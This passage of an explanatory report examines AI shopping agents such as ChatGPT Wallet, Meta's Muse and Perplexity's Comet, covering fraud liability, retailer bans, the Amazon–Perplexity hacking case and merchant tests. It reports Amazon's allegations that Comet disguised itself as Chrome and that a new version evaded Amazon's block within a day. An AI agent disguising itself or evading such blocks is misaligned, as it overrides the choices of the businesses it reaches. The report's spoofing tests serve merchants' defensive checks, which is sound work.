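These are inferences from rules written for human shoppers, and a network may have special terms for agents. But public statements suggest that the existing approach will continue. Mastercard tells merchants that purchases by certified agents carry the same protections as standard commerce and that merchants' own fraud protections stay active. Jack Forestell of Visa told Fortune (2026) that Visa will apply essentially the same tests to agent purchases as to any others: whether the customer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. Neither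 Mastercard nor Forestell says in these statements that liability moves to the issuer merely because an agent placed the order.

Accounts of the launch don't address whether Wallet's fingerprint check counts as authentication under the card networks' rules. The check resembles those that can move fraud liability to the issuer, but OpenAI runs it and the shop isn't involved. A merchant can get a partial answer from its own records, because an authorized card payment usually comes with a code showing whether the network treats it as authenticated. A merchant that receives Wallet orders should ask its payment provider what the code shows for those orders.

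Even a full transfer of fraud liability wouldn't cover complaints about the goods. It could also lead issuers to decline more agent orders, since they would have to pay for fraud on those orders.

OpenAI's announcement leaves the shop in the seller's usual position. In *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, Justt, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, similarly concluded that the merchant stayed the legal seller under OpenAI's earlier protocol and was fully liable for disputes. Justt sees one advantage in this, which is that chargebacks alert merchants to fraud or poor service. Merchants may never get that information if an AI company keeps them out of the dispute process.

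Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds for agent purchases. Handling a chargeback means running the process that decides who pays, so Visa has not necessarily promised to cover the loss.

### The banks' warning

On September 22, 2026, seven weeks before Wallet's launch, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of customers' privacy. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) puts the number of banks at six. *美银等多家银行警告* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of the Reuters report, names five: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One.

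The banks said that customers are keen to use shopping agents but that the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. They also don't know whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help. The banks warned that an agent may ask for card details and type them into a shopping site, and that it may steer the customer toward a payment method with weaker protection. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, also reported the banks' concern that agents could weaken payment security.

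Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reported that the banks also proposed principles for developing the technology, including disclosing when an agent takes part in a purchase, making its decisions more transparent and protecting customer data. They want AI shopping services to work with one another, and customers and merchants to be free to choose among them.

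Wallet addresses the two specific dangers fairly well. The dot never gets the real card number, and the customer pays by card, with the card's usual protections. Wallet does less about disclosing an agent's involvement, unless the tokens carry a marker that issuers can read. The banks' warning also reflects their own interests. Customers call their bank when a purchase goes wrong, and a bank that knows an agent was involved can investigate the claim better or reject it more easily.

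### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the payment industry can verify an agent's authority to spend but not its authority to judge. In Wagman's hypothetical example, an agent with a $5,000 vacation budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a deal from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The customer authorized every payment, and every business delivered what the agent ordered, so a valid token and a signed mandate would both support the charges.

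For now, Wallet customers make most of the judgments themselves because they see the items and total each time. A careful customer would probably notice a booking for the wrong weekend, but is less likely to notice a missing baggage allowance or one wrong digit in a shoe size. The argument will be stronger if OpenAI lets customers approve purchases in advance, since the record would then show a budget and a category but no particular item.

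Visa acknowledges part of the problem. Forestell told Fortune that disputes may need different treatment when the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both fine but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects for this reason. Better data would show that the error arose between the customer and the merchant, but Visa would still need a rule for who pays for it. Forestell made these comments in June, so they aren't a reply to the banks or to Wagman.

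OpenAI relies on the approval step and on existing card protections for "eligible disputes", such as those over defective items. Shoes in the wrong size aren't defective, so that example wouldn't cover them. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, wrote before Wallet's launch that no platform involved in agent shopping had published terms specifying who bears the loss when a scam merchant manipulates an agent. It also found that OpenAI's terms require individual arbitration and bar class actions. Few customers would start an arbitration on their own over $120.

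Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays for such losses, perhaps choosing whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar during the switch to chip cards, when it made whichever party hadn't adopted chips pay for certain counterfeit fraud. In a case like the shoes, this test would often make OpenAI pay. If the approval record lists size 10, OpenAI's software could compare it with the cart just before paying, at almost no cost. The shop can't make that comparison without the record. The case against OpenAI is weaker if the approval screen showed size 9, because the customer could also have caught the mistake.

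OpenAI would need some way to fund those refunds. It takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, whereas Instant Checkout charged merchants 4%, according to Global News. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $4.80 on the shoes and need 25 such sales to cover one full refund. Wagman warns that fees may also lead an agent's operator to favor the merchants that pay it. The companies writing the technical standards are unlikely to agree on who is liable, since each would prefer that another party bear the loss.

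### Why identifying the agent doesn't relax the filter

A merchant's approval cutoff depends on both the estimated chance of fraud and the loss from a bad order. Knowing that a bot placed the order may lower the first, but it doesn't reduce the second. Riskified complains on merchants' behalf that a merchant who approves an order because the token was valid still has to repay the bank.

The electronics shop from the earlier example, which earns only $10 on a good $200 order, should refuse an order with a 9.1% risk of fraud. Suppose the shop could win some disputes, either because the issuer bears the loss or because the issuer finds the approval record convincing. When the shop wins, it keeps the $200 but still spends $20 on fees and staff time, so it loses $10 on the order.

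| Share of disputes the shop wins | Average loss on a fraudulent order | Approval cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | $210 | 4.5% |
| Half | $110 | 8.3% |
| 60% | $90 | 10% |

The shop would have to win about 55% of its disputes before it made sense to accept the order. It can't plan on that rate if it doesn't know whether Wallet purchases count as authenticated or whether OpenAI will supply the record in time.

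Even disputes that the merchant wins can contribute to fees. Visa monitors each merchant's fraud reports and disputes relative to its online sales, and merchants with too many can face fees. A fraud report can count toward that total even when the issuer absorbs the loss.

Complaints about the agent's mistakes are a separate cost. If the shoes cost the shop $70 and a chargeback adds $20 in fees, losing the dispute costs it $90 unless it gets the shoes back. Accepting a return might cost $10 in postage, so a sensible shop will often take back the wrong size even when it wasn't at fault. If agents choose the wrong size more often than people do, the shop also pays for the extra returns.

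Agents still place only a small share of online orders, so a shop that declines doubtful agent orders loses little revenue. It also avoids disputes in which another company holds the best evidence.

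## Why some companies refuse shopping agents on purpose

Some companies turn shopping agents away even when they recognize the agent and accept that a real customer sent it. Better filters and valid payment tokens don't help in these cases, because the company has decided not to accept orders from agents.

### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, United Airlines announced that it was restricting access for "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants". According to its announcement, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the restrictions apply to its own digital platforms and to bookings through travel agencies and aggregators, so a customer can't get around them by sending a dot to a travel site. The airline didn't explain how agencies would detect an agent.

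United gave three reasons. Customers who share their login details with an assistant may expose sensitive information. The assistant may buy something, change an account or spend airline miles without the customer meaning it to. Some automated actions may also break federal aviation rules. For example, a human has to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

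United also changed its contract of carriage, the terms that every passenger accepts when buying a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new clause, which forbids using an AI agent to make, change or service a ticket or to buy anything else from the airline. The definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and software that only searches for flights, so Schlappig warns that it could cover tools for finding seats to book with miles. The ban applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so approving a purchase in Wallet doesn't exempt it. Tunguz points out that United can cancel without notice a ticket that an agent booked.

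The ban is broader than United's reasons justify. The check-in rule justifies involving a human at check-in, but not stopping an agent from booking a seat a month earlier. Having customers approve each purchase would prevent many unintended ones, yet United bans supervised agents too. Account security is the best of the three reasons, because a payment token hides the card number but doesn't protect the customer's account password. But it doesn't explain a ban on bookings that need no login.

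United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). The report is brief and comes from a small news site, but this commercial motive would explain why United's policy also covers travel agencies. Delta Air Lines reportedly refuses agents too, though details of its policy are scarce.

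### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of September 20, 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. In a pop-up, Amazon told people who sent Muse to the store that an unauthorized agent was violating its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists Amazon's complaints: Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit, the agent doesn't identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleges that Muse scrapes account data, and that agents bypass its personalization and so show people products without regard to their shopping history.

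Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because the agent uses them from secure storage. Meta and Amazon could both be right, since Meta can store a password that its AI model never reads, and Amazon can still object to another company holding its customers' passwords.

Amazon's stated position covers more than Muse. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that applications offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect each business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which have to respect restaurants' decisions. Amazon used almost the same sentence about another agent in November 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, so this is a settled policy. It would apply equally to dots, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon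 is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

Amazon accepts some automated shopping, and the dispute is mostly about whose agent does it and on what terms. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes a partnership in which OpenAI's technology could improve Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, alongside Amazon's "buy for me" feature.

### Advertising, add-ons and the customer relationship

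Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that security is the lesser reason for these refusals. Stores like Amazon sell basic products at close to cost and make their profit on advertising and extras, which a shopping agent skips. Tunguz cites the dollar amounts below from the companies' annual filings for 2025.

| | Amazon, without its cloud business | United |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $588.2 billion | $59.1 billion |
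| Income an agent might reduce | $68.6 billion from advertising | $4.8 billion from seat and bag fees |
| Share of revenue | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Operating income | $34.4 billion | $4.7 billion |

The revenue shares are substantial, but Tunguz's claim that such income supplies all of the profit is less certain. For Amazon, the claim assumes a profit margin of about 50% on advertising, which gives $34.3 billion, almost exactly the company's operating income. At a 30% margin, advertising would earn $20.6 billion, or 60% of operating income. For United, Tunguz compares fee revenue with operating income without subtracting the cost of providing those services. The comparison also includes another $3.2 billion, partly from credit cards and lounges, much of which doesn't depend on who makes the booking. Passengers will also usually pay for their suitcases whether or not an agent bought the ticket.

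The immediate loss would also be small. Suppose agents made 5% of United's bookings and bought 20% fewer seat and bag upgrades than people do (both numbers are invented). United would lose $48 million a year, or about 1% of its operating income. Agents' real share of online orders is well below 5%, so lost add-on sales can't fully explain a ban in 2026.

Control over future customers is probably a stronger motive. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the customer relationship. A customer who tells a dot to find a good coffee grinder leaves much of the choice of shop to OpenAI's software. If millions of people shopped this way, OpenAI could charge shops for access to them, as travel sites charge hotels. A company that waited until then to refuse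 agents would lose many more sales than it would by refusing them now.

Shopify's behavior supports the commercial explanation. It provides the software for independent online stores and earns about 3.1% of each dollar it processes, whether a person or an agent places the order. In September 2026, it opened checkout to browser agents in every eligible store, according to Tunguz. This evidence is imperfect because the stores, rather than Shopify, generally bear the cost of fraud.

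### The case for letting customers use agents

Perplexity, the AI company behind the Comet browser, has made the fullest argument for agents, because Amazon took it to court. It argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* explains. If a customer may log in, compare products and place an order, the customer's agent should be able to do the same. Perplexity also said that Comet stores login details securely and that Amazon should welcome easier purchases. It called Amazon's legal threats "bullying", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026).

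Amazon's comparison with food delivery is weaker for a dot using Wallet. A restaurant that joins a delivery app has to deal with couriers and a new ordering system, while a dot's order comes through the shop's normal checkout and the shop sends the goods to its own customer. But a customer's consent to the dot doesn't bind the shop. A shop can usually choose how it sells, and customers can still buy from it themselves.

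The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organizations filed a brief supporting Perplexity (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of anti-hacking law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). Rejecting that reading would protect people and companies from liability for using or making an agent, but it wouldn't force a shop to accept one.

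In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems whether or not websites can create legal barriers through their terms. If they can, people may take on serious legal risk without realizing it. A customer who asked a dot to compare a dozen shops would first need to check a dozen contracts. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic. Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

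### How companies refuse an agent

A company that refuses shopping agents usually starts by prohibiting them in its terms of use. Terms are easy to change and can cover every agent at once, but they don't stop an agent from visiting the site, and many customers never read them.

A technical block keeps a shopping agent off the site if the company can recognize the agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

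A company can still cancel an order after the agent gets through checkout, because it has until delivery or departure to find out that an agent placed it. This can be much worse for the customer than an immediate refusal. A customer can buy another grinder if the first order is canceled, but may have to pay a far higher fare to replace a plane ticket canceled a week before a wedding.

Companies can also ask bots to stay away from their websites with robots.txt, a public text file that lists the parts of a site that named crawlers should avoid. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages in bulk. In November 2025, Amazon added rules for two OpenAI bots, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, according to Modern Retail (2025). Dots now also use the name ChatGPT-User, so a rule Amazon wrote a year before Wallet may apply to Wallet's agent too.

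Robots.txt is a poor fit for shopping agents for several reasons:

- It isn't legally binding, and bots can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes.
- A rule for a particular bot needs a name. Muse had no user agent for Amazon to put in the file, according to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.
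- The file can close the checkout page to a bot, but it can't make an exception for purchases that a customer has approved.
- Its instructions are for crawlers. The developer of an agent that visits one shop for one customer can argue that the agent is closer to a browser, and browsers don't consult the file.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

When these methods fail, a company can sue. In about late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents in its store. Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

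Amazon sued within days, accusing Perplexity of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. Under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or went beyond its authorization, and obtained information. It also has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

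On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained through them. Chesney delayed the order for seven days (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then paused it before it could take effect on March 17 (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

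On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the court the first federal appeals court to rule on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for the next step. Only the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the help of a tool and that Perplexity probably didn't access it.

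They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". This is a setback for the security argument, but the finding is about Amazon's evidence on one browser, and another company might have better evidence about another agent.

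Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon is now relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

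The computer-fraud claim is therefore much weaker than it was in March, but the appeals court didn't reject it for good. The judges ruled only on Amazon's chances of success, given the evidence at that stage. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's own servers communicated with its store, the main reason for the August decision would no longer hold.

That point matters even more for ChatGPT Wallet because a dot uses a browser in OpenAI's cloud, so OpenAI's machines contact the shop directly. Cooley warns that agents face a greater legal risk if they don't route their traffic through the user's computer, and that how much control a developer has over its agent could also matter. An agent that shops can recognize more reliably, because it runs on one operator's machines and signs its requests, may therefore have less protection under this ruling than one that runs in a browser on the customer's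 laptop.

The courts also haven't decided whether Amazon can win on its terms of use or other grounds. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with users. Amazon's customers have accepted those terms, but Perplexity may argue that it hasn't. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users if they are the ones accessing the store. Closing a customer's account would be cheaper than suing, and the threat of it would deter many people from using shopping agents.

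Nothing in the August ruling requires Amazon to let agents in. It blocked Muse less than seven weeks later.

### Why identification makes refusal easier

Amazon's letter to Perplexity demanded that Comet's agents identify themselves and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Once an agent identifies itself, Amazon can block it without the operator's cooperation.

If an agent imitates Chrome, a shop has to identify it by its behavior and will sometimes block human shoppers by mistake. If the agent signs its requests, the shop can block every signed visit without affecting anyone else, often by changing one setting.

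Signed requests, which let shops identify agents, should reduce accidental blocks and make deliberate ones more reliable. They could also lead to more refusals, because a shop that used to let some agents through to avoid blocking people could now block signed agents without that risk. An operator that identifies its agents may then lose sales to a competitor that hides them. If too many shops use signatures only to keep agents out, operators will have less reason to sign.

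Disguising an agent also carries risks. Amazon made Comet's disguise a central part of its lawsuit, and a customer whose disguised agent gets through may still lose the order later. Identification lets a company accept some agents and refuse others. United bans only "unauthorized" agents, and it would need a way to recognize any agent it authorized. A shop that recognizes a dot on the first page can refuse it clearly, before the customer has approved anything, so the dot can look elsewhere.

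A signature reaches only the website that the agent visits. If a dot books a United flight through a travel agency, the agency receives the signed request, but United receives an ordinary booking unless the agency passes the information on. United could still identify the purchase as an agent's if the payment carried a marker and the card network shared it with the airline. That marker, meant to reassure merchants that the customer approved the purchase, would then also show United that the customer had broken its rules.

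## How often agent purchases succeed and what improves the odds

At a shop that bans agents and can recognize them, a dot's chance of success is close to zero. At other shops, it depends on the filters, the checkout form, the customer's bank and the dot's skill at shopping. A purchase succeeds if the dot orders the right item once, the payment goes through and the shop doesn't cancel the order. If the dot orders two coffee grinders instead of one, the purchase counts as a failure even if the bank approved both charges.

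Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 test that measures all of this across many live shops. Each existing test covers part of it.

### What the tests measured

The largest test, run by Visa on 22 models, stopped before payment. Each model made 15 attempts to shop for televisions, laptops or hair appliances, for a total of 330. About 57% succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (2026). The five agents that cost the most to run averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%. Each of those groups made only 75 attempts, so some of the gap could be luck. Roberts (2026) reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents using Gemini and Muse scored highest.

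In about 23% of all attempts, the model failed but still chose something to buy. A Wallet customer could catch such a mistake on the approval screen.

A much smaller trial used live shops and real money. In *I Gave My AI Agent $25*, Jozefiak describes loading $25 onto a virtual debit card and telling an agent to buy a gift. The agent chose a fidget slider, which Jozefiak thought was perfect, but spent five hours at four large Polish online stores without completing a purchase. At the marketplace Allegro, Cloudflare immediately detected and blocked the automated browser. Amazon's Polish store had no guest checkout, and the agent couldn't get the login details from the computer's encrypted password storage.

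Four failures in a row would happen one time in 16 even if half of such attempts normally succeeded, so this trial can't establish a success rate. It does show that purchases can fail for a reason unrelated to fraud or bots, since some shops sell only to customers who log in.

In the Human Forward test, about half of the large retailers and brands didn't let assistants buy. The test covered far more shops than Jozefiak did, but it counted shops instead of attempts and included deliberate refusals.

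Ordinary software bugs can also stop an agent. QA.tech, which sells automated testing, reports in *How do you test a checkout flow with AI?* that it found checkout validation bugs at nine of 72 European online stores. One form rejected a British mobile number typed with a space. Another accepted the postcode 00000, which wouldn't stop an order, so nine in 72 isn't the rate at which purchases fail.

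Search Engine Journal's *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn’t The Hard Part* says testing by QAwerk, a software-testing agency, showed that checkouts aren't ready for agents. The article is based on an email interview with QAwerk's founder, Konstantin Klyagin, and doesn't give the number of shops, attempts or failures. Klyagin had not seen a verified case of an agent causing a client's checkout to fail.

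Klyagin described a fault that could stop an agent's purchase. On a client project called Pridefit, two parts of the sales process kept separate copies of the same plans, with small differences in price. A person might not notice, or might refresh the page, but an agent could choose a plan from one copy and get stuck when the checkout compared it with the other. This is plausible, but Klyagin is predicting how agents would behave based on an ordinary software bug.

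### Why growth in orders is a different measure

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in February 2026 that orders from AI-powered search had grown 15-fold since January 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. That figure doesn't measure how many purchase attempts failed, and it may include people who found a product through AI and paid for it themselves.

Orders can grow quickly while agents become less reliable. If 50 of 100 attempted purchases succeeded one year and 750 of 3,000 succeeded the next, orders would have grown 15-fold while the success rate fell from 50% to 25%.

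Low sales are just as hard to interpret. DoorDash and Uber reported agent orders in the hundreds, compared with hundreds of millions of rides and deliveries, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI vyřešilo platby agentů. O nákupu teď rozhoduje váš bot firewall* (2026). That could mean agents fail to complete orders at these companies, or that few people have asked agents to order rides or deliveries.

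### How small failure rates add up

Without measured rates for each check, an invented example can at least show how they combine. Suppose 95% of dots' purchases pass the bot filter, 97% of those get through the checkout form, 95% of those pass the fraud filter, and the issuer approves 97% of the rest. The chance of passing all four is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.85.

So 15% of purchases fail, although no single check stops more than 5%. A customer who orders one item from each of three shops gets all three about 61% of the time (0.85³). If shops later cancel 2% of accepted orders, the success rate for a single purchase falls from 85% to 83%.

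The agent also has to choose the right product. If it did so 57% of the time, as in Visa's test, and nobody corrected its mistakes, the overall success rate would be about 48%. Eliminating all rejections by merchants and banks would raise that to 57%. Using models as good as the five most expensive ones would also raise it to 57%, even with the rejections. Wallet customers should do better than 48% because they can have the agent choose again when they see the wrong product.

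Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a single purchase succeeds because each rate counts only the orders that reached that check. Multiplying rates measured separately on all orders would be wrong because the results of the checks may be related. For example, both filters look at the network address, so an order that passes the first is probably more likely than average to pass the second.

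The 61% figure is less reliable because failures tend to cluster by shop. If 85 of 100 shops accept every order from a dot and the other 15 accept none, a purchase from a shop picked at random still succeeds 85% of the time. But three purchases from that shop either all succeed or all fail, so the chance that all three succeed is 85%, not 61%.

In the 100-shop example, retrying at the same shop doesn't help, but trying a different shop raises the success rate from 85% to about 98%. If failures were random, retrying once at the same shop would raise it by the same amount.

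Failures can also cluster by customer. Suppose the 3% of purchases that issuers decline all come from customers whose banks reject every agent payment. The chance that a customer gets three things from three shops then rises slightly, from 61% to 65%, but 3% of customers can't buy anything with a dot. A single average wouldn't show this, so a useful test of Wallet would report results by shop and by card issuer.

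### How to tell the failures apart

Customers and merchants see different signs of each failure:

| Where it fails | What the customer sees | What the merchant sees | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot filter | The dot can't open the site, or waits on a verification page | Nothing in the sales records | Firewall or bot-filter log, with the rule that applied |
| Checkout form | The dot reports an error or asks for more details | An abandoned cart | Website error log |
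| Fraud filter | Often "card declined" | A blocked payment | Fraud tool's score and rule |
| Issuer | Often "card declined" | A failed charge | Payment provider's record of the issuer's response |
| Later review | A confirmation, then a cancellation | A canceled order | Order history and reviewer's notes |

A merchant that looks only at its payment records will overestimate how often agent purchases succeed. Of the 1,000 attempted purchases in the example above, the bot filter stops 50 and the checkout form stops another 28, so 922 reach the payment stage. The merchant completes 849 of those and calculates a success rate of 92%, but the true rate across all 1,000 attempts is 85%.

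The bot-filter log can also help show whether a purchase was blocked by accident or by policy. A rule that names OpenAI's agent suggests that the merchant, or its vendor's default setting, blocks that agent. If the log shows only a high bot score, the filter probably misidentified the agent.

Customers can't read these logs, but they can narrow down the cause. If the same page opens normally in their own browser, the problem is probably with the bot, not the shop's website. If a payment failed and the bank has no record of a request, the bank didn't decline it.

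A customer who contacts the shop should give an order number or email address rather than the last four digits of their card. The receipt may show different digits because the dot paid with a token, according to Park (2026) in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a post on a Korean developer forum. A support worker who searches by the real card's digits may conclude that there was no order.

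### OpenAI's playbook, measure by measure

The measures in OpenAI's launch-day guide for merchants, the Commerce Partner Playbook, deal with different failures, and some have little to do with blocked purchases.

Merchants can best keep their bot filters from blocking agents by letting requests signed with Web Bot Auth through both the firewall and the content delivery network, the service that delivers a website's pages from servers around the world. The two may have separate rules, so a merchant that changes only one set can still block the agent. This helps only at shops that want agents' orders.

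According to Park, the playbook tells merchants to make sure their fraud filters read the user signals in a header called `Forwarded`. An intermediary ordinarily uses this header to pass on information about the person or device it is acting for, such as a network address. If the header includes the customer's own network address, the filter can compare its location with the billing address instead of having only a data center's address to check.

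Anyone can write a `Forwarded` header, so a merchant should rely on one only if the request has a valid signature from a known agent. The merchant should also check whether the signature covers that header. The ChatGPT Agent signature that Willison recorded in 2025 didn't cover it, so it couldn't show whether anyone altered the header after the agent signed the request.

The playbook also names Stripe, Adyen and Riskified as providers that can approve agents' orders, according to AI Founders. Using one of them may reduce false declines, but the merchant's own rules still apply.

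*OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) includes product feeds among the playbook's topics. A feed is a file or data stream that lists a shop's products, prices and stock. It can help an agent find the right grinder and avoid one that has sold out. But a feed is another copy of the shop's data, so it can introduce the kind of mismatch that Klyagin found at Pridefit. A merchant should check the feed against the price and stock at checkout as well as the product page.

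The playbook also covers setting up a business profile in ChatGPT. That may help customers find a shop, but it has no obvious effect on whether a filter blocks an agent's purchase.

None of these measures directly changes the issuer's decision, but they might prevent some later cancellations if the merchant's reviewers see the same signals as its fraud filter.

### A test merchants can run

A merchant can test its settings with four cases. The first two show whether it recognizes the right agent, and the last two show whether it trusts that agent too much.

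| Test | Right result | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A recognized agent places an ordinary order | The shop accepts it once, and nobody cancels it | A challenge, a decline or a second order |
| An unsigned bot uses the name ChatGPT-User | The filter treats it as unverified and applies its ordinary bot rules | The shop lets it in because of the name |
| A bot sends a signed request with one protected part altered | The signature check fails, and the log records an invalid signature | The shop still treats it as OpenAI's agent |
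| A recognized agent places a suspicious order | The bot filter lets it in, and the fraud filter declines it or sends it for review | The shop approves the order because the signature is valid |

The merchant can't produce OpenAI's signature, so for the first test it can ask a ChatGPT Pro subscriber with Wallet to buy something inexpensive. For the other signed requests, it can create a test key and configure a private copy of its website to recognize that key as an approved agent's. To create an altered request, it can sign a request for the coffee grinder's page and send that signature with a request for the toaster's page.

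The suspicious order should look like fraud for reasons unrelated to the agent. It could contain six expensive espresso machines, with a delivery address far from the billing address and an email address created that day. If the order is suspicious only because it came from a data center, declining it would show that the filter blocks agents.

Mastercard recommends that merchants trigger errors, such as an invalid payment or an out-of-stock item, and check that the agent can recover. Klyagin recommends sending many checkout requests at once, since a system that handles people well may fail when software sends requests faster than people do. He also recommends checking that refunds go through correctly on the first attempt.

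These tests are better at finding a bad setting than at measuring a success rate. If 5% of agent orders failed at random, 20 test orders would all succeed 36% of the time. Because filter rules and thresholds change, a shop that passes in October may fail during the Christmas rush. It makes sense to repeat the tests after every major update and to watch the results of real agent orders in between.

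### What a direct interface avoids

A direct interface replaces the shop's web pages with messages between the agent's software and the shop's server. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed for Instant Checkout, is one example. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* and OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* describe a process that would work like this for a coffee grinder:

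1. ChatGPT asks the shop's server to create a checkout session, which holds the item, delivery information and payment information.
2. The shop replies with the shipping options, the tax and any errors the customer should see. It recalculates the total if the customer chooses another option.
3. The customer presses "Buy", and ChatGPT completes the session with a payment token.
4. The shop accepts or declines the order and takes the payment through its usual provider.
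5. If the order changes later, the shop sends ChatGPT an update.

With such interfaces, the agent doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA, interpret a page or find the right button. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* lists CAPTCHAs, rate limits, page layout changes and complicated scripts among the causes of failure they are meant to remove. Mastercard expects this to improve reliability but gives no completion rates.

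The remaining checks work much as they do for a browser order:

| Check | Browser checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bot filter | Can challenge or block the dot on any page | Mostly avoided, if the shop lets OpenAI's network addresses reach its server |
| Checkout form | The dot has to read and fill in the page | The shop returns a specific error, such as `out_of_stock` |
| Fraud filter | Still applies, with data from OpenAI's browser | Still applies, with little browsing data but some risk signals from OpenAI |
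| Issuer | Can decline the charge | Can decline the charge |
| Later cancellation | The shop usually emails the customer | The shop can also update ChatGPT |

Problems are also easier to diagnose because OpenAI attaches a unique number to each request, which both it and the merchant can look up in their logs. With a browser order, they may have to match records by time, page and order number.

Fraud checking may be harder for orders placed through this protocol because they lack the usual browsing data. Riskified, which sells fraud-protection tools, warned that these orders leave merchants with fewer tools to protect themselves. A direct interface could therefore reduce accidental blocks by the bot filter, but the fraud filter could still reject some legitimate orders.

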